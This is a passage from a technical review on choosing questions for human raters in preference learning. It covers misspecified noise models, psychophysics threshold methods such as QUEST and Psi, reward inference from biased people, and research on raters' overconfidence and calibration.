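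Lowering the learner's β from 1 to 0.1, while keeping the simulated people's β at 1, removed the bias here too. This drastic change raises the assumed error rate for a gamble with a value of 2 from 12% to 45%. If two hypotheses give that gamble values of +2 and −2, an answer changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.2 instead of 7.4.

The main error in this simulation is the shape of the preference function rather than overconfidence. In both the regression and the gambles, the learner assumed either the right amount of noise or too much, whereas overconfident raters would lead it to assume too little. The results show that assuming more noise can protect against a wrong preference function, but they do not measure the harm from assuming too little. The simulation also fixed the learner's β in advance, so it does not test how a learner would perform if it estimated β from the choices,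 as some experiments with real users do.

### Understated noise with the right shape

Two studies of robust design include simulations in which the learner understates the noise but has the right formula for everything else. Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated a linear regression in which large errors were more common than the learner assumed. They also simulated an A/B test, where the experimenter decides how many people see each of two variants, with counts that varied more than the learner assumed. Each result comes from 10,000 simulated experiments.

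With ordinary Bayesian updating, the typical error in the regression's estimated parameters was 0.26 for designs chosen by EIG and 0.68 for random designs. In the A/B test, the errors were 0.106 and 0.109. EIG therefore kept its advantage in the regression and did no worse than random designs in the A/B test. However, the learner's credible intervals contained the true parameters much less often than their stated probability. This fits the earlier calculation for raters with a single error rate, where understating that rate at first harms the updating but not the choice of questions.

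Barlas and colleagues simulate a rater closer to an overconfident one. The simulated person compares two baskets of three goods and moves a slider between 0 and 1 to show which one they prefer and how strongly. The true noise is four or ten times what the learner's model assumes. For two baskets that differ by 1 in utility and whose contents are a distance of 9 apart, the slider lands on the wrong side 2% of the time under the assumed noise, 31% with four times that noise, and 42% with ten times.

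A learner that gave each answer 60% of its normal weight, both in scoring questions and in updating, had a low prediction error after ten questions, whether it assumed the right amount of noise or too little. Even lower weights sometimes improved predictions further. The results average over the two noise levels, with 25 runs of each, so they do not show how quickly predictions worsen as the noise is further understated.

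Understating the noise slightly may do little harm. In another of their tasks, the learner had to locate two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. It assumed noise of 0.5 when the true noise was 0.8, but ordinary EIG still used the data effectively.

### Choosing representative questions

Assuming more noise makes a learner less certain without making its questions more representative. Tang and colleagues change the selection rule instead, starting from a decomposition of the prediction error into three parts:

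- **Misspecification bias** is the squared distance between the truth and the best model in the learner's class. More data can't reduce it.
- **Estimation bias** is the squared distance between that best model and the one the learner has fitted.
- **Error amplification** is twice the product of the two distances, with their signs. It is positive if both errors point the same way and negative if they offset each other.

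For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the best model in the class predicts 12. If the fitted model predicts 15, the squared error is 25, which is 4 + 9 + 12. If it predicts 9, it is also 3 away from the best model's prediction, but the squared error is 1, which is 4 + 9 − 12.

EIG takes no account of whether the questions are representative or whether the errors amplify each other. The researchers' first new rule, R-I, adds representativeness:

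R-I = EIG × (1 − λ · D_after / D_before)

Here D measures the distance between the questions asked so far and the cases on which the model will be used. It is computed before and after adding the candidate question. The designer sets λ. If one question would shrink the distance by 10% and another by 2%, the factors at λ = 1 are 0.10 and 0.02, so the first question ranks higher even if its EIG is a quarter of the second's. At λ = 0.25 the factors are 0.775 and 0.755, so the ranking depends almost entirely on EIG.

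The second rule, R-IDeA (representative, informative and de-amplifying), also favours questions where the two errors currently point the same way, because new data there should bring the fitted model closer to the truth. Since the learner cannot observe either error, it trains a second model to fit the same answers but disagree with the first, and favours questions where the two models differ widely.

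The argument for this substitute has a gap because the size of a disagreement does not determine its direction. In the example, fitted predictions of 17 and 7 both differ from the best model's 12 by 5, but only the prediction of 17 has errors in the same direction. The experiments therefore support R-IDeA better than the theorem behind it does.

Tang and colleagues tested the rules on fitting a line to a curve, locating signal sources, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. As a purely representative alternative, they drew questions at random from the test cases. In the main comparison for each task, R-IDeA predicted better than EIG, random questions and R-I when the model was wrong. When the model was right, all the methods ended with similar errors in the curve-fitting task. R-IDeA's questions were the least representative in the source-location and blood-sampling tasks, so representativeness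 cannot explain all of its advantage.

R-IDeA's advantage depends on its settings. With λ at 0.25, it did worse than choosing questions at random in the drug task and in a version of the curve-fitting task with a more complicated curve. With λ at 1, it did worse than random choice in the source-location task, though still better than EIG. The researchers have no method yet for choosing the settings, and someone labelling real data would not know the truth needed to tune them.

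Occasional wild answers are another weakness. R-IDeA did worse than ordinary EIG when Barlas and colleagues contaminated 30% of the observations in a regression. A rater's lapses could cause similar problems, though none of Tang and colleagues' tasks involves a person choosing between two options.

### Inferring rewards from irrational people

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies a learner whose model of the person is wrong. The learner watches a simulated person act and infers which reward the person is pursuing. It selects no questions, so all the harm comes from updating with the wrong model.

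The researchers gave their simulated people one bias at a time, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control over chance events. In the simplest setting, a person moves between ten states by choosing one of two actions. The learner considers 64 candidate reward functions and applies Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure comes from its assumptions about the person.

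By default, the learner assumed random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with β fixed at 10. When a person had a systematic bias instead, the learner did much worse than with the right model of that bias. In some cases, on average, it gave the true reward less probability than it had given before seeing any behaviour.

In one example, a short-sighted person moves through a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. The person goes to the nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger one. The default model doesn't account for short-sightedness, so the learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

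An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of the harm. In many cases, a learner did better than one using the default model if it was given the type of bias but not its strength, or if it modeled a person's limited planning horizon as steep discounting of the future. The default model always used β = 10 for people with biases, so these comparisons do not show whether a lower β would have limited the harm.

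Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can reveal more about their rewards than rational ones if the learner models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, so their behaviour provided 1 bit. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards, so their behaviour provided almost no information.

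Random errors in comparisons can reveal the size of a reward gap. A rater who never errs picks the better answer whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A Bradley–Terry rater with a β of 1 picks it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a learner can estimate the gap from repeated choices, but it needs the right error rate to do so correctly.

Some wrong assumptions about how people choose are much worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashier one. A robot that does not know this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. A rater who cannot check a claim and picks the more fluent answer could mislead a reward model in the same way. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

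Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases designed by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

### Wrong shape, wrong noise and real raters

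The simulations that compare EIG with random questions under a wrong model divide by what the learner gets wrong.

| Simulation | What is wrong | Assumed noise | EIG against random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman and colleagues, regression | Shape of the curve | Correct | Worse |
| Sloman and colleagues, gambles | Shape of the preference function | Correct | Worse |
| Tang and colleagues, regression | Shape of the curve | Correct | Worse |
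| Abdulsamad and colleagues, regression | Spread of the errors | Too low | Better |
| Abdulsamad and colleagues, A/B test | Spread of the errors | Too low | About the same |

EIG seems to lose to random questions because of errors in the shape. Overconfident raters could produce either kind of error. If they overstate their reliability by a similar amount everywhere, the case resembles the last two rows, and the learner mostly becomes too certain. If they overstate it most on hard pairs, the learner has the wrong relation between difficulty and error, which is an error in the shape. The calculation with deceptive pairs suggests that selection would then perform much worse, but none of these simulations tests that pattern.

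Simulated raters cannot show which pattern is common, because their programmer decides how they err. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of vibrations by information gain and tests the method on a simulated user who always picks the better option. The user's confidence, from 1 to 5, is proportional to the difference in utility. The learner recovers the preferences accurately, but this user cannot be overconfident. Simulated raters also do not tire, change their standards or share a taste for fluent answers unless someone programs them to.

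Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because researchers cannot control which biases a person has and have no independent record of the person's true reward. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) combines simulations with a user study to capture effects that rule-based simulated users miss.

Most of the simulated problems are also small, so their results may not carry over to reward models. The learner in the gamble simulation estimates one unknown number, whereas a reward model has thousands or more. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated robot learns a person's preferences from comparisons. It needed 958 random questions to reduce its prediction error to 10%, compared with 563 chosen by EIG. This advantage disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest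 number tested, EIG needed more questions than random selection.

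## Experiments in which people answered adaptively chosen questions

Perception researchers have used a model of the observer to choose which comparisons to show people since at least the 1980s. A participant might watch two clouds of moving dots and say which is faster, and a program then uses the answers so far to choose the next pair of speeds. The experimenter knows which cloud was faster and so can count errors directly, which isn't possible in most preference studies.

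### The psychometric function

The model of the observer is called a psychometric function. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, define it as the relation between the strength of a stimulus and the proportion of correct answers. In a choice between two clouds of dots, the strength is the difference in speed. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, use a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model does. In simplified notation it is

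P(correct) = g + (1 − g − λ) / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of the stimulus strength, m is the midpoint of the curve, and g is the chance of guessing right, which is one half with two options.

The threshold is the strength at which a person is right 75% of the time. Like the reward in preference learning, it is the unknown that the questions are meant to find.

The slope b is how quickly accuracy rises with strength, and it corresponds to the rationality coefficient β. With a slope of 7.3 and a lapse rate of 2%, doubling the strength from the threshold raises accuracy from 75% to 94%, and halving it lowers accuracy to 55%. With a slope of 4.3, the figures are 88% and 61%. The match with β is imperfect because a lower β means more errors at every reward gap, while a shallower slope around a fixed threshold means more errors on easy questions and fewer on hard ones. In both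 cases, the learner updates its beliefs less after each answer.

The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains on the easiest questions, and it means the same in preference learning. Some studies instead report the rate of random answers, which is twice as high when there are two options.

### QUEST, Psi and psi-marginal

Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST in 1983. It starts with a probability for each possible threshold and sets the first question at the most probable one. After each answer, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and sets the next question at the new most probable threshold. ZEST, a similar method, uses the mean of the distribution instead. Neither method calculates entropy. Both fix the slope and the lapse rate in advance, as a preference learner may fix β.

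The Psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced in 1999, keeps a joint distribution over threshold and slope. It chooses the stimulus whose answer should leave that distribution with the lowest entropy on average, which is the same as choosing the stimulus with the highest expected information gain (EIG).

Psi can use questions to learn the slope even if the experimenter only wants the threshold. Psi-marginal, which Nicolaas Prins published in 2013, treats the slope, the lapse rate or both as nuisance parameters, unknowns that affect the answers but are not of interest. It averages over them before calculating the entropy, so a question scores well only if its answer is expected to narrow down the threshold. A preference learner could treat β the same way, using a range of possible values instead of one. That learner would still give a score of zero to the check question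 in Golovin and colleagues' swapped-buttons example.

These methods also apply to preferences. Watson's *QUEST+* extends QUEST to estimate several unknowns at once, including slope and lapse rate. Watson lists scaling items from paired comparisons as one of its uses, which is the same task as fitting rewards to choices with Gaussian noise.

### When people lapse more often than assumed

An unexpected lapse misleads a learner most on an easy question. Suppose the learner is built on the assumption that people answer at random on 2% of trials. The predicted chance of an error on an easy question is then 1% if the person can see the difference and 50% if not, so one error multiplies the odds that the person cannot see the difference by 50. If people actually answer at random on 25% of trials, the correct factor is only 4.

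Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, studied this problem with 31 children aged 6 to 7, 39 children aged 7 to 9, and 19 adults. Everyone judged which of two clouds of dots moved faster, under three procedures:

- QUEST, with an assumed lapse rate of 2%.
- A staircase, which makes the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one.
- The method of constant stimuli, which uses a list of speeds fixed in advance.

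Each procedure included 16 catch trials, questions so easy that an attentive person should always get them right. In these trials, one cloud moved at 1.5 degrees per second and the other at 8. Lapses are easier to detect on catch trials than on ordinary adaptive questions. If a person answers at random on 10% of trials, the error rate rises from 25% to 27.5% at the threshold and from 0 to 5% on catch trials. Sixteen catch trials are still a coarse test, because this person would get all of them right 44% of the time.

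About half the participants (52%) made no errors on catch trials. The younger children made more errors than the older ones, who made more than the adults. Witton and colleagues cite a higher error rate from their earlier work, in which 350 schoolchildren got 19% of easy catch trials wrong, while lapse rates in trained adults rarely approach 5%.

Manning and colleagues could estimate thresholds reliably for 70 people. After adjustment for age, those who missed at least one catch trial had an average threshold of 1.37 degrees per second, compared with 0.97 for those who missed none. Lapses may not have caused this difference, because people who find the whole task difficult may also miss the catch trials, which are easy.

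The researchers therefore simulated an observer with a known threshold of 0.97 and varied how often it answered at random. They ran each procedure 2,000 times at each rate and estimated the threshold in two ways. They took the procedure's own final estimate, which for QUEST is the most probable threshold, and they also fitted a complete psychometric function to the same answers, with the slope free to vary.

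| Procedure | Own estimate minus refitted estimate, no random answers | The same, 40% random answers | Rise in refitted estimate from 0 to 25% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 0.19 | 2.57 | 0.19 |
| Staircase | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Constant stimuli | – | – | 0.26 |

Thresholds are in degrees per second. When 40% of answers were random, QUEST's own estimate was more than three times the true threshold. When 25% were random, refitting limited the rise in the estimate to between 19% and 27% of the true threshold.

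Both QUEST estimates use the answers to the same questions, so most of the extra bias came from how QUEST interpreted the answers, not from which questions it asked. Refitting still reduced the bias when the researchers fixed the lapse rate at zero, and they suggest that the free slope was responsible. The difference that remained without any random answers came largely from QUEST's assumed slope.

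The data from people show a similar gap. QUEST's own estimates averaged 1.75 degrees per second, and the refitted ones averaged 0.93. People's refitted thresholds were also lower under QUEST than under the staircase (1.19) or constant stimuli (1.20), which was not true of the simulated observer. Manning and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that more varied questions may have reduced boredom. If so, the choice of questions can change how accurately people answer, and a fixed model of the observer does not account for this.

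### When the assumed slope is wrong

Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, looked for the best slope to assume when people differ. They tested how well 260 people, most of them children, could see depth from small differences between the two eyes' images, and results from 215 passed the quality checks. They report each person's spread, the inverse of the slope. With a spread of 1, accuracy climbs from near chance to near its maximum as the stimulus becomes ten times stronger. Measured spreads ranged from 0.03 to 3.5 and did not depend on age. On average, people answered at random on 2% to 3% of trials.

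The results on bias come from simulated observers, which the researchers built with the thresholds, spreads and lapse rates they had measured. They estimated these observers' thresholds with ZEST in runs of 30 questions. Assuming too steep a slope produced more bias than assuming too shallow a slope, although a slope that was far too shallow also caused bias. They recommend assuming a spread between the 60th and 80th percentiles of those found in the population. For the two-choice task, the recommended spread was 1.7 and the average person's was 1.0, so the recommended slope is about 40% lower than that of a person with the average spread.

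Most, but not all, earlier simulations reached the same conclusion. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues cite one in which a maximum-likelihood method did better when the assumed slope was too steep, while QUEST did better when it was too shallow. Whether the advice to assume less reliable observers holds therefore depends partly on the method.

They also compared ZEST, using the recommended slope, with methods that learn the slope during the test. After 20 to 30 questions in the four-choice task, the Psi methods overestimated thresholds by 38% to 45%, whereas ZEST was within 1%. Beyond about 200 questions, bias was negligible for every method. The researchers acknowledge that ZEST had an advantage, because they tested it on the same population of observers they had used to choose its slope.

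Chopin and colleagues ranked the methods differently in a 2026 study that was entirely simulated. They ran each method 2,000 times at each of 13 thresholds, with between 60 and 120 questions per run. Psi-marginal treated the slope as unknown but assumed a fixed lapse rate of 1.75%, while the simulated observers' true lapse rates varied from 0.5% to 3.5%. Psi-marginal and a variant with an adjustable search grid did best overall. With 60 questions, they were about as precise as Psi with 120.

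The longer tests may explain part of the disagreement, because they give a method that learns the slope more answers to learn from. The choice of slope for ZEST may also matter. Chopin and colleagues' observers had spreads distributed evenly between 0.2 and 2, and ZEST assumed a spread of 2, which is the top of that range and above the 60th to 80th percentiles recommended in the earlier study. Together, the two studies suggest fixing a cautious value when labels are few and the population is well known, and otherwise treating the value as unknown.

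Neither approach helps if the assumed curve has the wrong shape. Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers whose accuracy peaks and then falls as the stimulus gets stronger, as can happen in depth perception. Every method that assumed steadily rising accuracy failed, with a median bias above 4,000%, so a true threshold of 20 would be estimated at more than 800. Under that assumption, an error on a very strong stimulus counts as evidence that the person needs an even stronger one. When the researchers allowed for a peak, the median bias fell below 5%. Preference raters could show the same pattern if, as Nadagouda and colleagues assume, people compare very different items unreliably.

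Allowing for a peak made it harder to recognise people who were only guessing. Psi and its adjustable-grid version assigned a measurable threshold to more than 21% of random responders. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% of them after 60 questions and 0.15% after 120.

### Fitting the rationality coefficient to people

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) study the same question in reward learning in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their learner estimates how much a person values each of four tile colours in a ten-by-ten grid. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of 1,000 possible reward functions, and it can learn from three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid; in a comparison, they choose between two routes; and in a stop, they halt the robot at some point along its route.

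To fit β, the researchers first give the person a known reward function to pursue, then find the β that makes the person's responses most probable. In simulation, they used four known reward functions and collected five responses for each. If all 20 responses were comparisons with a reward gap of 1, and the person chose the better route in 16 of them, the fitted β would be ln(16/4), or 1.39.

A small calibration set can make a learner overconfident. If the person gets all 20 comparisons right, the best-fitting β is infinite. At a reward gap of 1, a person whose true β is 3 would get all 20 right 38% of the time, so a designer would need to cap β or use a prior for it.

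The simulations compared a fitted β, the true β and a default of 1. The main measure was regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that is lost by acting on the inferred reward. When simulated people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, regret was clearly higher with the default than with the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. When people were more reliable than that, the default raised regret only slightly, but it made estimates of the rewards' sizes less accurate. Underestimating β is therefore safer for deciding what to do than for measuring how much better one option is than another.

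The paper explains this asymmetry with three short proofs. If a person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting reward functions whatever β the learner assumes. Raising β concentrates the learner's beliefs on fewer reward functions. When a person errs, the probability of the mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

Fitting β also helped with several systematic biases that the formula does not describe. The default learner had a regret of 0.37 when it learned from demonstrations by simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly drawn to extreme rewards. Fitting β reduced the regret to 0.11, and using the correct model of the biases reduced it to 0.05. Fitting β did not help when people were too optimistic about what would happen.

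In another test with short-sighted people, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the other two, and raising it to 5 made it worse. So for at least one bias, assuming more random error gives some protection even though the errors are not random. Chan and colleagues' simulations did not test the effect of changing the default β, which was always 10.

Ghosal and colleagues then let the learner choose the kind of feedback by EIG. They found that β affects which kind is most informative, even when β is the same for all three kinds. Demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable (high β), and comparisons when they were unreliable (low β). Someone giving a demonstration has many options, and an unreliable person will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison can limit the choice to two informative options. A learner that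 overestimates β may therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

To separate the two harms, the researchers gave the learner the correct β for choosing, for updating, for both or for neither. In one case, the assumed β was 1 for every type of feedback, but the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The correct β mattered most for choosing, because it led the learner to choose comparisons. In another case, the assumed β was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The learner already chose mostly demonstrations, which were the most reliable type, so the correct β mattered more for updating. When the learner overestimated the reliability of every type and comparisons were the most reliable, the correct β was important for both choosing and updating.

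These results fit the earlier calculation with deceptive and plain pairs, where selection worked poorly because the questions were ranked in the wrong order under the assumed error rates.

### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. The screen showed each participant the reward for every colour, so the researchers could compare responses with a right answer. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

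The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the participant did not press a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw a trace of both routes and a count of the steps on each colour. To test each reward function, they fitted β on a person's responses to the other four, for a total of 35 tests.

| Feedback | p-value, fitted β against β = 1 | Approximate standardised difference |
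|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| Chosen from both by EIG | 0.0001 | 0.75 |

The paper plots each method's performance but doesn't report the differences as numbers, so the values in the last column are estimates based on the p-values and the number of tests (35). Each value is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between paired tests. By these estimates, fitting β helped most when the learner also chose the feedback.

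The evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 suggests. The test treats the 35 results as independent, but they come from seven people, and each person's responses to one reward function also helped set β for the others. All participants gave the same number of demonstrations and comparisons, in a fixed order, so the learner seems to have chosen from responses already collected. The study therefore does not show how people react when an algorithm sends them a series of questions chosen to be informative.

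The fitted β made no significant difference for comparisons alone, which is the result most relevant to reward models. Participants were nearly always right, so a default of 1 was not too high for them. The large benefit in the third row comes from choosing between a hard kind of feedback and an easy one. A learner that asks only for comparisons would benefit similarly only if some of its pairs were much harder than it assumed. The study did not ask participants how confident they were.

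### When stated confidence guides the selection

Chung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, asked ten analysts at a large financial company for their confidence and used it to choose questions. The analysts looked for emails in which employees might be sending out confidential data. For privacy reasons, the analysts saw only details such as the subject line and attachment names. A separate team that had read the complete emails supplied the correct labels.

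In a first study, each analyst labelled 20 emails in each of eight rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Three of the analysts each trained a model alone. For these models, higher average confidence in a round went with a larger improvement in the next, with a correlation of 0.44. The researchers took this as a sign that confidence could stand in for the reliability of a label, and built it into the selection rule for a second study:

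score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × model uncertainty + confidence

Diversity is high for emails unlike those already labelled, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as labelling proceeds. The last term predicts how confident an analyst will be about a new email, based on its similarity to emails the analyst labelled confidently. The comparison method used the same score without this term.

The researchers describe information gain as the difference between the model's uncertainty and the analyst's. The two entropies in the EIG formula express the same idea, but the researchers' score is a heuristic and does not calculate an entropy for the analyst. The score uses what analysts say about themselves instead of the assumed error rate, so an overconfident analyst will receive more of the emails they are likely to get wrong.

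Over the study, models trained with the rule had an average F1 score about 10% higher than models trained with the comparison method (p = 0.002). Their score after ten rounds was about 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged emails that are real anomalies with the share of real anomalies that the model flags. Analysts also labelled slightly more emails correctly with the rule, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). They were significantly more confident than with the comparison method only in the first five rounds. By the end, average confidence had fallen to around 60% under both methods, because few emails remained that the model was uncertain about but the analyst was not.

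The researchers then divided the analysts by the final score of the models they had trained. Those whose models scored at least 0.70 had labelled more emails correctly but were less confident than the rest. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence in this better group (correlation 0.33) and to fall with confidence in the other (−0.60). Across all the analysts, the more confident ones tended to label fewer emails correctly.

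If the second pattern is real, the rule sent the weaker analysts the emails on which they were least reliable, but there are too few data to establish the pattern. Each correlation rests on ten points, which appear to be rounds rather than people, since there were only ten analysts in total. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the first correlation and from −0.9 to 0.05 for the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, and the difference between them falls just short of significance (p = 0.052). Rounds labelled by the same people are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

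A further problem is that the researchers grouped analysts by the quality of the models trained on their labels, so the better group almost certainly labelled more accurately. The groups also saw different emails, because each model selected its own. The weaker group's models selected emails with more uncertain predictions, which may have been harder for anyone to label. Poor labels could therefore have led to harder emails and then to more poor labels, whether or not confidence played any part.

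A stronger test would first measure each analyst's calibration on a common set of emails, then randomly assign analysts to selection with or without the confidence term. Chung and colleagues recommend measuring calibration first in practice too. They advise companies to screen or train analysts before labelling begins, and to use confidence for selection only if it is well calibrated.

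## How well raters' confidence predicts their reliability

Psychologists have measured for decades how well people's stated confidence matches their accuracy, mostly with quiz questions that have known answers. Researchers have rarely done this for people who compare language-model answers, so the quiz results are still the main guide to how reliable a rater is when they say they are "90% sure".

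### Informative and calibrated confidence

Confidence is informative if raters are right more often when they are more confident. Informative confidence is enough to sort labels from most to least reliable. But if a learner converts confidence into an assumed error rate, the stated confidence must also match how often raters are right.

A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates the two properties. It starts from the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, their review of the research, break this score into three terms:

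score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

Here N is the number of answers and c is the share that are right. The person gave nₜ answers with stated confidence rₜ, and a share cₜ of those are right. The middle term measures miscalibration. The last term, which Murphy called resolution, measures how well the confidence levels separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

The raters in the earlier example report 75% confidence on hard questions and are right 60% of the time, and report 85% on easy questions and are right 90% of the time. With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, their score is 0.1875 + 0.0125 − 0.0225 = 0.1775. A rater with the same accuracy who reports 75% on every question is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.1875. The miscalibrated confidence is more useful, but a learner cannot calculate the error rate directly from it.

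### The hard–easy effect

In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then give a probability from 50% to 100% that they are right. They are overconfident in most such tasks. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared 16 experiments and sub-experiments in which average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% and average confidence from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so average confidence was a very good predictor of which tests were hard, but it varied less than half as much as accuracy. People were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect.

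When people know nothing about a subject, their confidence can fail to predict their accuracy at all. Participants were right 53% of the time when guessing whether European or Asian children had made certain drawings, and 47% of the time when guessing whether stocks would rise or fall. Their confidence showed no sign of calibration in either task. A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. People who had studied ten labelled samples of European and American handwriting identified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people who had studied the same samples without labels. The group given labels was also much better calibrated.

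Good calibration on average can hide the effect. In a 1960 experiment that the review describes, five people listened to words through noise, after practice tests that let them check their confidence. They seemed well calibrated overall, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about clear ones. This uneven pattern is the kind of miscalibration that misleads selection by expected information gain (EIG).

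The same stated confidence can also correspond to very different accuracy in different tasks. In a college exam, students gave 77% of their answers with complete certainty, and 98.7% of those answers were right. In a study of stock-market forecasts, people expressed complete certainty in 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and only 12 of those 40 (30%) were right. A designer therefore cannot measure how accurate raters are when certain on one kind of question and assume they are equally accurate when certain on another.

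Expertise did not remove the problem. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both and were no better calibrated in their own field. Weather forecasters, who had usually spent years giving probabilities, were the main exception, but the review doesn't establish which part of their experience was responsible.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

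*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate, as when someone gives too narrow a range for the length of the Nile.

Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

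| Quiz difficulty | Average score | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. Moore and Healy's theory predicts the opposite pattern for overplacement, with people believing they are worse than others at hard tasks and better at easy ones. A rater's belief that they are better than their colleagues is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of their own error rate.

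The theory explains both patterns without assuming that people are vain. After a quiz, people have only a rough idea of how they did, so they sensibly combine it with what they expected beforehand. If someone expected a score of 5 and gives that expectation 10% of the weight, an impression of 1 leads to an estimate of 1.4, and an impression of 9 leads to 8.6. People know even less about others' scores, so they pull those estimates further towards their expectation.

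Overprecision is more persistent. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, fewer than half of the ranges contain it. Changing how researchers ask the question changes the size of overprecision but does not reverse it. Researchers cannot distinguish overprecision from overestimation when people choose between two answers, as raters do in a preference comparison, because being too sure of a choice is an example of both.

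### Is the hard–easy effect an artefact?

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's confidence reports can produce the hard–easy effect by itself. Suppose that half of the questions are hard, with a 60% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The rater always knows which kind a question is, but one report in five is wrong, giving 90% for a hard question or 60% for an easy one. Average confidence is then 66% on hard questions and 84% on easy ones. The rater seems overconfident by 6 points on hard questions and underconfident by 6 points on easy ones, although overall confidence and accuracy both average 75%.

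Juslin, Winman and Olsson added two objections in 2000. The confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so when people can only guess, any error in their reported confidence must be an overestimate. Overconfidence is defined as confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck that lowers accuracy also raises measured overconfidence. When the three researchers corrected for both problems in a review of earlier quiz studies, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared.

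To check for one possible artefact, Lichtenstein and colleagues had already used earlier participants' answers to assemble a hard test and an easy test of 50 questions each, which they gave to new groups of 48 and 45 people. Calibration on each test was essentially the same as on the hard or easy questions within a longer, mixed test. Neither luck in the original answers nor people's adjustment to a mixture of difficulties can therefore explain the effect. But the test doesn't rule out random errors in the reports or effects of the ends of the scale, because these would affect the new groups too.

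This dispute matters less for a learner than for a psychologist. When the rater in the example reports 90%, the answer is right 84% of the time, so a learner that accepts the report uses a 10% error rate when it should use 16%, whether the gap comes from random reporting errors or from a bias in how people think. The cause does affect the remedy, since averaging several reports about the same question would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias.

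Another objection is that quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, and nobody can be well calibrated on a set full of misleading questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that overestimation shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject. Moore and Healy reply that a random draw includes more easy questions, on which people underestimate themselves, and that people judge their performance better in a familiar subject.

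Even if the objection is right, overconfidence may still be a problem for active learning. The objection implies that people can be well calibrated on a random sample of questions and overconfident on a selected one, and a learner that maximizes EIG selects its questions. If it favours pairs on which raters are more confident than their accuracy warrants, it will produce a set of misleading questions like those the critics blame for overconfidence.

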